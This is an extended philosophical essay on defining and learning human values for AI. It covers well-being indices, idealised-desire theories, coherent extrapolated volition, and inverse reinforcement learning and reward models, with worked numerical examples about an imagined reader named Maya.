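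The data also do not determine how much each part of the index should count. If one person scores 9 for happiness and 4 for meaning, another scores 4 and 9, and their other scores match, their averages are identical. Surveying more people would not prove that either life is better.

This matters if engineers make flourishing a target for AI systems, as Laukkonen and colleagues propose. They warn against maximising well-being as a single objective, and against systems that push people towards values hidden in the design. Training a system to raise scores on this index would build in its authors' choice of questions and the assumption that a point of financial security is worth as much as a point of meaning.

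Psychologists who work on self-determination theory make the more specific claim that everyone needs autonomy (acting willingly), competence (being effective at what one does) and relatedness (closeness to other people). Beiwen Chen and colleagues tested this in 2015 with 1,051 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Satisfaction of each need predicted well-being independently of the other two, and frustration of each predicted ill-being. The relationships were about equally strong in all four countries.

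Louis Tay and Ed Diener had already found something similar on a larger scale in 2011, using answers from 60,865 people in 123 countries. They studied a wider set of needs, including food, safety and respect, and found that fulfilling them was associated with higher well-being in every region of the world.

These results are evidence that some of the same things make people's lives go well in different cultures. But they don't rule out cruelty as a potentiality worth realising, since a skilled torturer with loyal colleagues could satisfy his needs for competence and relatedness. The studies also measured well-being largely by asking people how satisfied and energetic they felt, which leaves something out if flourishing requires justice.

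Chen and colleagues asked participants how much they wanted each need satisfied, and found that this made no significant difference to how strongly satisfaction was associated with well-being. People with little desire for autonomy still tended to feel better when they had more of it. This is the study's most interesting result for the developmental view because it is evidence that something can be good for a person who does not currently want it. A defender of desire theories could reply that these people might have wanted more autonomy if they had known how they would feel.

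## Are a person's values what they would want if better informed?

A desire theorist might say that people would have wanted more autonomy if they had known how they would feel. This claim relies on idealised desires, which are what people would want under improved conditions. On this view, a person's good depends on their idealised desires rather than their actual ones.

Defining a person's values as what they would want if better informed seems to turn potentiality into fact. It is a fact about Maya now that she would want certain things if she understood her life better, just as it is a fact about an unbroken wine glass that it can break. Those things may be nothing like the record of her evenings. If her good depends on facts of this kind, even someone who thinks values are facts about people's present condition could accept that her good includes things she has never chosen.

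In a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, crazy88 and a co-author trace the idea that a person's values are what they would want if better informed to the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In 1874 Sidgwick considered the view that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him.

### Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus

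The American philosopher Peter Railton (1986) developed the idea in *Moral Realism* using the example of a sick traveller called Lonnie. Lonnie feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk because it would remind him of home. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach and make the dehydration worse. Clear fluids would soon make him feel better and would also help with his homesickness.

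To explain why clear fluids are good for Lonnie although he wants milk, Railton proposes a procedure:

1. Take an actual person, A, who is ignorant and confused in the usual ways.
2. Imagine A+, who is A with complete and vivid knowledge of his own body, mind, history and surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no tendency to choose bad means to his ends.
3. Ask A+ what he would want himself to want if he were in A's actual position.

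The third step exists because an adviser and the person he advises have different needs. Lonnie-Plus already knows everything, so he has no use for a guidebook, but Lonnie might be much better off with one. Crazy88 and the co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film and needs to look up the times, which a fully informed version of that person would already know. If we asked advisers what they wanted for themselves, we would conclude that information has no value for the people who lack it. Lonnie-Plus also has to consider Lonnie as he is, including how unpleasant he would find the clear fluids.

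According to Railton, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings. A well-informed adviser would recommend the fluids in response to those facts, but the recommendation doesn't make the fluids good for him. Railton compares the adviser to someone who knows all the relevant physics and judges that a sample of uranium has a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate. The laws of physics make the chance one in five, and the expert's judgement only reflects it.

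They include facts about which new tastes Lonnie could acquire, so Railton's theory gives weight to some unrealised capacities. Music is already good for the man who hates it but could learn to love it if his adviser, knowing how much he would enjoy it and how tedious the lessons would be, would want him to pursue it. If the adviser would not want this, the man's capacity to love music has no bearing on his good.

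Railton also describes how people's wants can come to match their good without an adviser. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he sees a sign for 7-Up, buys a few bottles because he knows the drink, and feels much better the next morning. After several such trips he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, though he may never learn why they work. On this account, experienced people's choices are better evidence of their good than beginners' choices. But the process is unreliable, and Railton thinks people quite often go through life without recognising some of their most basic interests. A culture can also teach people to want what is bad for them.

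The theory does not exclude cruelty. Railton accepts that some people might need repulsive things in order to flourish. He would call their desires morally bad, but he does not rule out that satisfying them could be good for those people. The adviser's answer to the selection problem therefore depends on each person's psychology, and Foot would have found some of the answers unacceptable.

### Can one adviser know every life?

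Lonnie-Plus only has to compare drinks. An adviser who tells someone how to live has to compare whole lives, and the philosopher David Sobel doubts that anyone could. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he argued that it is unworkable to define a person's good by what they would want if fully informed. He grants that actual desires can mislead. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), he gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible.

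Crazy88 and the co-author set out an argument by Sobel, who assumes that a person has to experience some lives in order to judge them, and that experiencing one life can prevent someone from experiencing another without bias. If an adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, then by the time he has been a surgeon and a rock star, he can't discover what it is like to be content in a village without having known anything else. So Sobel considers an adviser who forgets each life before the next and gets all the memories back at the end. But suddenly remembering village life alongside thousands of other lives is very different from having lived it.

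The process might also drive the adviser mad. We could stipulate that he stays sane, but then he might no longer resemble the person he is supposed to advise. Even a sane adviser might regard an ordinary life as we would regard our own lives after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati raised a related objection, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. Someone who bluntly points out her friends' faults needs empathy to understand how they feel. Her adviser must have empathy, because he has to understand everything. But if she has none, she may not care what he wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover would. Rosati also doubts that any adviser could fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and a resolutely insensitive one. He would have to change so completely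 between them that he would have no settled personality with which to prefer either.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her objections apply only to theories that require an adviser to know everything about a person's options. A more modest theory could require only what the person is capable of knowing. This weaker requirement is sensible, but it depends on what "capable" means. Tom, who has never studied Greek, is capable of speaking it only in the sense that he could learn it, and Maya is capable of knowing what a practised reader knows only in that same sense. The modest theory therefore needs a way to determine which of her potentialities count, which is what the adviser was meant to settle.

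Another reply is that advisers don't have to be perfect. *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's summary of Sobel's paper, rejects what it identifies as the paper's key premise, that the judge of lives must never err. In the discussion below the summary, one commenter imagines that Alice spends her only day of life reading a good book while Bob spends his being beaten up by baboons. Nobody has to live both lives to know which is better. This answers Sobel in easy cases, but people mostly want advice when it is hard to tell which option is better.

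### Does it matter what you learn first?

Even if a person could take in all the relevant information, what they ended up wanting might depend on the order in which they learned it. Suppose Ben puts a weight of 0.5 on adventure, where 0 means he cares only about staying close to home and 1 means he cares only about adventure. Reading an explorer's memoir moves the weight halfway towards 1, and nursing his sick father halves it. If he reads the memoir first, the weight rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375, so he ends up preferring home. If he nurses his father first, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625, so he ends up preferring adventure. With 20 experiences, there would be more than two quintillion orders to consider.

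Railton was aware of the problem. We know roughly how learning one fact changes a person's desires, as when Lonnie finds out what milk would do to him. Railton suggests we could build up to full information through many such steps if their order made no significant difference, which he admits is "a big 'if'". He also accepts that several sets of wants might be equally good for a person.

A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* defends a similar tolerance of vagueness by pointing out that some people are clearly bald, even though no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else. If some well-informed versions of Ben recommend one life and some another, perhaps neither life is better for him. This is easier to accept when the choice is between two pleasant towns than when one version of Ben has become a pacifist and another a soldier, and each is appalled by the other.

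Another commenter on *Against utilitarianism* quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who questions why an adviser needs information and compares the adviser to a watch. We check a watch's battery because the time is independent of what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would always be right, and we would have no reason to check. Likewise, if the adviser's wants make something good, it is unclear why a well-informed adviser is better than an ignorant one.

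Railton can answer that his adviser does resemble a watch, because the adviser responds to independent facts about Lonnie. But then he needs to explain why those facts constitute Lonnie's good. This is easy for facts about dehydration, since almost everyone wants to recover from it, but much harder when Ben is deciding what kind of person to be.

### Experiences that change the judge

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the American philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this kind of planning fails for some choices, even when the person is careful. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned in any other way and also changes what they care about most. Her best-known examples are having a first child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire.

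According to standard decision theory, a person should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. A woman deciding whether to have a child might put the chance that it goes smoothly at 0.8. The expected value of having a child is then 0.8*s* + 0.2*d*, where *s* is the value to her of smooth parenthood and *d* the value of difficult parenthood. Paul argues that if *s* and *d* depend on what being a parent would be like for her, she can't know them until she is one.

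Asking parents may not settle whether someone should have a child, because parenthood may have changed what those parents want. Suppose everyone who becomes a vampire reports loving it and never wanting to go back. They are judging with a vampire's desires, and someone who now finds drinking blood disgusting may reasonably wonder whether those desires should count. Likewise, an ideal adviser who has been a parent may prefer parenthood because it changed him, while one who hasn't lacks the knowledge that was supposed to qualify him.

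Critics reply that people who don't know what an experience feels like can still use evidence about how others fared. This reply works in many cases. For example, a patient can sensibly choose an operation because most people who had it recovered. It works less well when an experience changes the standard by which people judge it, because people may then be highly satisfied afterwards whether the experience improved them or indoctrinated them. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

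### Wanting to want something

Having a child transforms people partly without their effort, but the philosopher Agnes Callard is more interested in people who work at changing. In *Aspiration* (2018), she discusses a student who takes a music appreciation class because she hopes to come to love classical music. Symphonies still put her to sleep, so she promises herself chocolate if she stays awake until the end.

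The student's present desires don't fully explain why she is taking the class. If she only wanted chocolate, she could eat it at home. She also dimly recognises that the music has a value she can't yet hear, and she expects to understand later why the class was worthwhile. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value the person has not fully acquired. An aspirant who acts on a proleptic reason knows that her grasp of it is still inadequate.

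An imagined adviser who already loves the music could describe exactly what is good about a late Beethoven quartet, but the student cannot yet act on the adviser's appreciation, so the adviser does not supply her missing reason. More information would not be enough to give her that appreciation, because she could read everything ever written about the quartets and still need to practise listening. If she just obeyed the adviser, she would be following a recommendation instead of acting on her own incomplete sense of the music.

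Railton could fairly reply that he was explaining what is good for people, not why they act, and that the student's adviser might well recommend the class. Callard therefore doesn't refute his account, but she identifies something that a list of present desires and an adviser's recommendations would both leave out. If Maya opens a long novel partly to impress a friend and partly because she suspects she is missing something, her suspicion is a fact about her now, but it is not a fully formed preference for novels. She may also be wrong, since people can work hard to acquire a taste for things that turn out to be worthless.

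### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied idealised desire to the question of what an extremely powerful AI should aim at. He begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives Fred box A has done what he asked without really helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

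Yudkowsky proposes that the system should work out what humanity would want under four conditions:

- People knew more, as Fred would if he could see inside the boxes.
- They thought faster, which he extends to thinking better.
- They were closer to the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, his volition does not include killing Steve.
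- They "had grown up farther together".

The fourth condition separates this proposal from Railton's, in which the adviser improves alone. Yudkowsky wants to know what people would become by arguing and living with one another rather than by making all their decisions in isolation, and he thinks some of these social influences make people nicer. He also hopes to capture moral growth, and asks which of today's ordinary practices later generations will see as we see slavery. This is much closer to the developmental view than only correcting people's factual mistakes would be.

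The system acts only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree strongly enough. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone might turn out not to want to become paperclips, but people might still disagree about the best pizza toppings.

Yudkowsky names three ways a prediction about someone's volition can be doubtful. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30 per cent chance you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is inconsistency, as when you would reject a banana if you had one but complain if you didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to you as you are now. Fred would accept the point about box B at once, so the distance is short. The distance would be medium if he needed a long education before he agreed, and long if he could not understand the conclusion at all.

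Distance, or how hard it would be for people today to understand what their better-informed selves would want, matters most when a system would act on those wishes. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent probability that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't follow. He thinks that might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not pushing everyone to fill their lives with them. He therefore wanted the system to require much stronger evidence to do something on people's behalf than to prevent something. If the predicted wishes became too uncertain (spread) or too contradictory (muddle), the system should ask a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

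By the time he published the essay, Yudkowsky had come to see the rules about agreement as something people might choose to live under, not necessarily as part of the starting design. He meant the extrapolation only as a first step. The system would find out what arrangement humanity wanted and could then replace itself with that arrangement.

In a comment on crazy88's post, Yudkowsky later explained how a machine might begin this calculation. It would model how a person decides, separate the person's values from their beliefs, replace those beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again. Suppose Lonnie gives recovery a value of 10 and believes that milk has a 0.8 chance of helping and water a 0.3 chance. Milk then scores 8 and water 3. If the machine replaces those chances with more accurate estimates of 0.1 and 0.9, milk scores 1 and water 9, although Lonnie's values are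 the same. But Yudkowsky acknowledged that an accurate model of a person would be messy, and that extracting consistent values from it would not be trivial.

### Many extrapolated selves

Extrapolation may also make agreement less likely. In a LessWrong discussion called *CEV*, one commenter argues that people differ more in who they would like to be than in their everyday wishes, so further extrapolation makes agreement harder. The commenter suggests first finding what people agree on, then extrapolating only from that. This might make agreement easier, but it would give more influence to people's present opinions, including those that later generations would be ashamed of.

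Crazy88 and the co-author consider whether Sobel's objections defeat the proposal. They point out that Sobel was attacking definitions of a person's good, which must be right in every case, whereas a method for learning about someone's good can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, starting at different ages and developing along different paths, that would vote and trade in a kind of parliament. No single version would have to live every life, so none would need amnesia.

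Crazy88 and the co-author acknowledge that they have not resolved Sobel's worry that an improved self might think the original self would be better off dead. They also note that if most possible lives would drive a person insane, a parliament with randomly chosen members might be a "vote by the mad".

Voting brings problems of its own. Suppose three future Mayas each rank becoming a reader, a chess player or a gardener:

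| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya 1 | reader | chess player | gardener |
| Maya 2 | chess player | gardener | reader |
| Maya 3 | gardener | reader | chess player |

Two of the three prefer reader to chess player, two prefer chess player to gardener, and two prefer gardener to reader. If they vote first between reader and chess player, and then between the winner and gardener, gardener wins. If they start with chess player and gardener, reader wins. Trading might break the deadlock if one Maya cares far more than the others, but someone would have to decide how to compare the strength of their wishes.

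### What if evolution explains the desire?

Evolutionary debunking arguments are a useful test of these procedures. Their premises are that natural selection shaped some of our values and that it does not track moral truth. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, compare this to learning that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you would no longer have good grounds for it.

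Some of these arguments have narrow targets, such as the desire for retribution or the tendency to favour one's own species. Others are meant to undermine all moral values. In both kinds, a value's evolutionary origin is a reason to doubt it. But if human values are defined as evolved intuitions, as has been proposed, that origin is part of what makes an intuition count as a human value.

Suppose two people who want wrongdoers to suffer learn that this desire evolved because it deterred cheats. One is embarrassed and gives it up. The other points out that her love for her children also evolved, and keeps both. If there are moral truths independent of what people want, one of them may be making a mistake. But if what is good for them depends only on their idealised desires, there is no independent truth for either of them to get wrong, and the evolutionary explanation is just another fact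 that they react to differently.

A system that extrapolates people's values would therefore have to predict how billions of people would respond to an argument that divides philosophers. Dale and Saad think any approach to AI values that can't handle such arguments is incomplete. They add that even an unsound argument could matter, because it might lead an AI system to change its own values. They favour a parliamentary approach too, and propose ways to develop and test it.

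### Who decides what counts as an improvement?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds idealised values attractive but doubts that they can have the authority their defenders want. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do this to him would call reading it brainwashing, but if he read it, he would say that it had opened his eyes. To find out what he would value under ideal conditions, we first have to decide whether those conditions include reading the novel.

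Requiring full information doesn't obviously help. Carlsmith points out that a being who knew everything would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy. It might tell him to choose machines that bounce light around in patterns he can't understand over a world full of happy puppies. He couldn't tell whether this being had seen something precious or had become alien to him.

Yudkowsky tries to avoid imposing conditions on people by including their own wishes about how the system should extrapolate their values. But people can be as torn about those wishes as about anything else. It is also unclear why a wish about one's desires should outrank the desires themselves, which is the question MacIntyre would have asked about Maya. If the system uses people's idealised wishes instead, the procedure is circular. Carlsmith compares it to choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the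 best voting system. He adds that a brainwashed person could sincerely endorse the brainwashing as an improvement, so endorsement from the idealised people a procedure produces is poor evidence in its favour.

One reply is that the different procedures might give similar results. Yudkowsky thought that different starting definitions of volition might converge, but allowed that they might not. Carlsmith accepts a weaker version of this reply. Hardly any plausible improvement of a person would leave them wanting to eat as many bricks as possible, so people can make real mistakes about what they value even if their better-informed selves disagree about much else.

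Another reply is to let the actual person choose which of their possible selves to listen to. People usually know less than the advisers they choose in ordinary life, so the actual person could have the last word here too, though this seems odd when their ignorance was the reason for imagining advisers. Carlsmith reaches a similar view, which he compares to existentialism. He thinks people can learn a great deal from their imagined selves, but no imagined self has authority over them unless they grant it. Sartre said something similar to his student, who could not discover whether he was a soldier or a devoted son before he chose.

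If Carlsmith is right, idealised desire turns only some potentialities into present facts, such as Fred's wish for box B and Lonnie's need for clear fluids. An AI system might also work out that several better-informed versions of Maya would disagree about whether she should become a reader, and explain to her why. But if Maya has not yet decided, the system could not work out which version to follow by computing more.

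## What can be learned about values from observed behaviour?

To simulate better-informed versions of Maya, a system would first need an accurate model of what she values now. Value-learning methods mostly build such a model from a person's choices and describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process has five parts:

- a set of states, such as Maya being at home and rested, or at home and tired;
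- a set of actions, such as reading and scrolling;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after an action;
- a reward function *r*(*s*, *a*), which gives a number for taking action *a* in state *s*;
- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The best policy brings the highest expected total of *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …, where *r*₀ is tonight's reward, *r*₁ is tomorrow's, and so on.

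An action's total value is its immediate reward plus *γ* times the expected value of the state it leads to. Suppose reading gives Maya a reward of 1 tonight and leads to a state worth 20, while scrolling gives her a reward of 3 and leads to a state worth 15. If *γ* is 0.9, reading is worth 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 and scrolling is worth 3 + 0.9 × 15 = 16.5. The best policy is to read, even though scrolling gives a higher reward tonight.

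In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy, whereas in value learning it infers the rewards from behaviour.

### Three ways to infer a reward function

The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. A typical system now works like this:

1. It records which actions a person takes in which states.
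2. It assumes some rule by which people turn rewards into actions, for example that they usually choose the best one.
3. It tries out a reward function and calculates how someone with those rewards would behave.
4. It compares that behaviour with the record, adjusts the reward function, and repeats until the two match.

Many reward functions can fit the same observed behaviour. If every action had a reward of zero, for instance, any behaviour would be optimal. Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour earned much more reward than the alternatives. Real behaviour is often too noisy for that, so later researchers mostly assumed that people choose better actions more often, but not always.

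Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that economists had independently developed nearly the same mathematics. They also describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which researchers at Google used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

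In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine only watches. In an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues formalised in 2016, it also acts. The game is a formal version of Russell's proposal and has four steps:

1. The person knows their own reward function. The machine doesn't, so it starts with a probability for each candidate.
2. The person and the machine act in the same environment, and the person's reward function determines how well both of them do.
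3. The machine watches what the person does and raises the probability of the reward functions that would make those actions likely.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected reward given what it still doesn't know, which may mean asking a question or waiting.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance of someone choosing answer A over answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, that chance is about 73 per cent. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that it still assumes a reward function can represent people's preferences.

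In their standard forms, all of these methods assume that the reward function is fixed. Inverse reinforcement learning uses one function to explain a person's behaviour from the first observation to the last. In an assistance game, the machine updates its beliefs about the person, whose reward function stays the same. A reward model usually applies one scoring rule to comparisons that many people made over weeks or months. Changing values can be modelled, but this requires a different decision process.

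### Three explanations of Maya's evenings

The usual rule for turning values into choices is Boltzmann rationality:

*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(*βU*(*c*))

Here *P*(*c*) is the probability that the person chooses option *c*, *U*(*c*) is how much the option is worth to them, including its effects on the future, and ∝ means "is proportional to". *β* measures how reliably the person chooses options that are worth more to them. If *β* is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the option worth most to them.

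Maya scrolled on 80 evenings and read on 20, so she was four times as likely to scroll. The formula gives the ratio of the two probabilities as exp(*β*[*U*(scrolling) − *U*(reading)]). If *β* is 1, the ratio is 4 when scrolling is worth ln 4 ≈ 1.39 more to her than reading. This is the preference model, in which she scrolls because she likes it better.

A reversed model fits equally well. If *β* is −1, Maya tends to choose whatever is worth less to her. Reading must then be worth 1.39 more than scrolling, since exp(−1 × −1.39) ≈ 4.

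A temptation model also fits her behaviour. Suppose that on reflection Maya considers reading worth 2 more than scrolling, but in the evening she feels a temptation of 3.39 to scroll. The net pull towards scrolling is 3.39 − 2 = 1.39, which again makes her four times as likely to scroll as to read.

| Model | *β* | How much more reading is worth to her | Temptation to scroll | Predicted scrolling |
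|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 1 | −1.39 | 0 | 80% |
| Reversed | −1 | 1.39 | 0 | 80% |
| Temptation | 1 | 2 | 3.39 | 80% |

Any given sequence of evenings has the same probability under all three models, so watching Maya for another thousand evenings under the same conditions would not show which one is right. But the choice of model matters for a system designed to help her, which should improve her feed if the preference model is right and help her put the phone down if either of the others is.

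Starting out uncertain, as the machine does in an assistance game, doesn't solve this problem by itself. An assistant might assume that *β* is 1 and that there is no temptation, and give equal probability to scrolling being worth 1.39 more than reading and to reading being worth 1.39 more than scrolling. After one evening of scrolling, it is 80 per cent confident that Maya prefers scrolling, and after two, 94 per cent. By the end of her record, the odds that she prefers scrolling are 4⁶⁰ to 1. If the temptation model is correct, the assistant is now almost certain of something false, because it was uncertain about her rewards but not about how she chooses.

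An experiment might not settle which model is right. Suppose Maya leaves her phone in a drawer upstairs, and this removes the temptation. The temptation model then predicts that she will read on about 88 per cent of evenings, because exp(2) / (1 + exp(2)) ≈ 0.88. If she does, that appears to refute the preference model, but someone could defend it by claiming that the walk upstairs makes scrolling worth 3.39 less to her, which would also make reading worth 2 more than scrolling.

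Most people would find this silly, since Maya goes upstairs for a jumper without a second thought. They would be assuming that she minds the walk about as much whatever she is fetching. That is a sensible assumption about how her mind works, but it doesn't come from the record of her evenings.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that choosing the simplest explanation that fits a person's behaviour, a principle known as Occam's razor, is not enough to identify their values. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the person's rewards into actions and includes all of their skills, biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

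Take Ravi, who plays chess every week and usually loses. Most people would say that he wants to win but plays badly. Other explanations predict exactly the same moves:

- Ravi wants nothing, and his planner just produces the moves he makes.
- He wants to make precisely the moves he makes, and he succeeds every time.
- He wants to avoid precisely those moves, and he fails every time.
- He wants to lose, but his planner pursues the opposite of whatever he wants.

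Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any complete explanation of Ravi's play has to contain enough information to generate his moves. The first three explanations on the list add almost nothing to that, so they are about as short as possible. The sensible one is probably longer, because it has to specify how far ahead he looks, when he gets tired and which traps he falls for. The last explanation is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so it is about equally long. Maya's reversed model is produced in the same way.

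The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that can express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer. They support this with examples such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person would have to include many details like this. But even if the conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible explanation from its reverse.

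More observation would not help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the system knows what the person would do in every situation. They conclude that the system needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone has made a mistake. For example, people who see Ravi groan when he loses his queen conclude that he wanted to keep it.

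Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacing simplicity with resource rationality, the idea that people make fairly good use of limited time and attention, for instance by relying on habits to save the effort of planning. A system using this approach gives more weight to decisions people make after thinking for longer. If Maya decided on a quiet Sunday to read more, that would count for more than what she does when she is exhausted at eleven at night. This would favour the temptation model and make the reversed one very unlikely. The proposal is promising, but it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because it relies on the kind of normative assumption they asked for, in this case that people's choices mostly make sense.

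### Which assumptions and data help

Suppose everyone agrees that Maya follows the Boltzmann rule with *β* = 1 and feels no temptation. We can then infer from her choices the difference in total value between reading and scrolling, but not how much of it comes from tonight and how much from the future. She might enjoy scrolling 1.39 more than reading tonight and expect the same future either way. Or she might enjoy it 3.39 more, but believe that reading tonight brings her closer to a future as a reader, and value that at 2. In both cases she reads on 20 per cent of evenings.

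In general, adding *γ*E[*h*(*s*′)] − *h*(*s*) to the reward for every action doesn't change behaviour. Here *γ* is the discount factor, *h* is any function that gives each state a number, *s* is the present state, and E[*h*(*s*′)] is the average of *h* over the possible next states. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that this ambiguity about the reward remains however rich the data is.

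The ambiguity starts to matter when circumstances change. If Maya learned that practice would never make her a better reader, the future benefit would disappear. She would still read on 20 per cent of evenings in the first case, but on only about 3 per cent in the second (1 / (1 + exp(3.39)) ≈ 0.03). A system that had learned the wrong reward function would predict this new behaviour badly, even though it had predicted her old behaviour perfectly.

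Rawat and Rust survey ways to reduce this ambiguity. If researchers know the reward for one action in every state, they can work out the rewards for the other actions. In a 2026 study of serial fiction readers, for example, Lee and colleagues assumed that giving up on a story has a reward of zero. Rawat and Rust warn that such assumptions are "far from innocuous", because a model based on a wrong one can still fit past behaviour perfectly.

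It also helps to watch the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. This can determine the rewards up to a constant, as long as the person's values are the same in both. Observing people who share a reward function but plan over different horizons can reveal both the rewards and how much they discount the future.

These results assume that the model of how people choose is right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which errors several popular models can tolerate. It concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate ambiguity and wrong models altogether, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

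People may also still be finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries many genres of film before deciding that thrillers are best. If an observer knows only that the person's choices become nearly as good as possible on average, the observer can learn to predict the best option just by copying the person's latest choice. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much better that option is than the rest. If the person follows the Boltzmann rule and their estimates of what they like become accurate over time, the observer can recover their values from how often the person chooses each option.

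In both cases the person's true reward function is fixed from the start, and they are only discovering it. That may be true of someone who finds out that she has always liked thrillers. It is less plausible for Callard's music student, who is trying to acquire a love of music she doesn't yet have.

Other people never learn accurately from experience. Suppose Maya enjoys half of her evenings on her phone, but remembers 60 per cent of the bad ones as good. She would then remember 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 80 per cent of her evenings as good, and behave just like someone with an accurate memory who enjoyed 80 per cent of them. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that an observer who sees only actions can never tell two such people apart. When they gave statistical classifiers records of up to 800 simulated choices, the classifiers did no better than chance.

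Intervening can help when the bias depends on what people already believe. People with confirmation bias overlook an option's failures more often the more confident they are that it is good. If an observer makes the option fail repeatedly, an unbiased person soon gives up on it, while a biased one sticks with it. In simulations by Biechy and colleagues, this separated the two types after 16 rounds when the observer also controlled which option people chose, and after 27 when people chose freely. The same test can fail for people who misremember at a fixed rate, like Maya in the example. The test would also mistreat real users, and Biechy and colleagues say designers should never fabricate outcomes. They leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

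### Can behaviour show what someone could become?

The Cosmos Institute's claim that behavioural data cannot capture what people have not yet become is most plausible when the data is one person's record of choices. Imagine that Noor scrolled and read on the same evenings as Maya, and that both then joined a reading group. A year later, Maya reads most nights and Noor has dropped out. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their earlier records, because those records were identical.

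According to Rawat and Rust, Kang and colleagues showed in 2025 that some inverse reinforcement learning methods leave the value of actions undetermined in states that the observed person never visits. For Maya, being a practised reader is such a state, since her record includes no evenings when she was one.

But a list of how Maya and Noor spent their evenings omits other evidence about how each might develop, which a system could observe before either joined the group. Maya said she wanted to become a reader, and Noor may never have said so. Maya may regret her evenings on the phone, and delete an app each Sunday only to reinstall it on Monday. She may also have gone from reading 5 pages at a sitting to 30, while Noor stayed at 5.

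The order of the evenings could also be informative. If 18 of the 20 evenings Maya spent reading fell in the last month, she would seem to be changing. A Boltzmann model with fixed values gives that record the same probability as one in which the 20 evenings are spread evenly, so it discards the evidence that she is changing.

Other people's development is evidence too. Suppose 1,000 people with records like Maya's joined reading groups, and 300 of them were reading most evenings a year later. Without knowing anything else about her, a system could estimate her chance of doing the same at 30 per cent. If 240 of those 300 and 210 of the other 700 had said beforehand that they wanted to become readers, the estimate would be 240 / 450, or about 53 per cent, for someone who said so and 60 / 550, or about 11 per cent, for someone who didn't.

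So the Cosmos Institute's claim is too strong if it means that behavioural data contains no information about unrealised capacities. But a prediction like this can still be wrong, because people who choose to join reading groups may differ from those who don't, and a prediction made with 53 per cent probability could easily be wrong about someone like Noor. The method also works only if somebody has already developed the capacity. Before writing was invented, even a complete record of human behaviour would have included nobody who could read.

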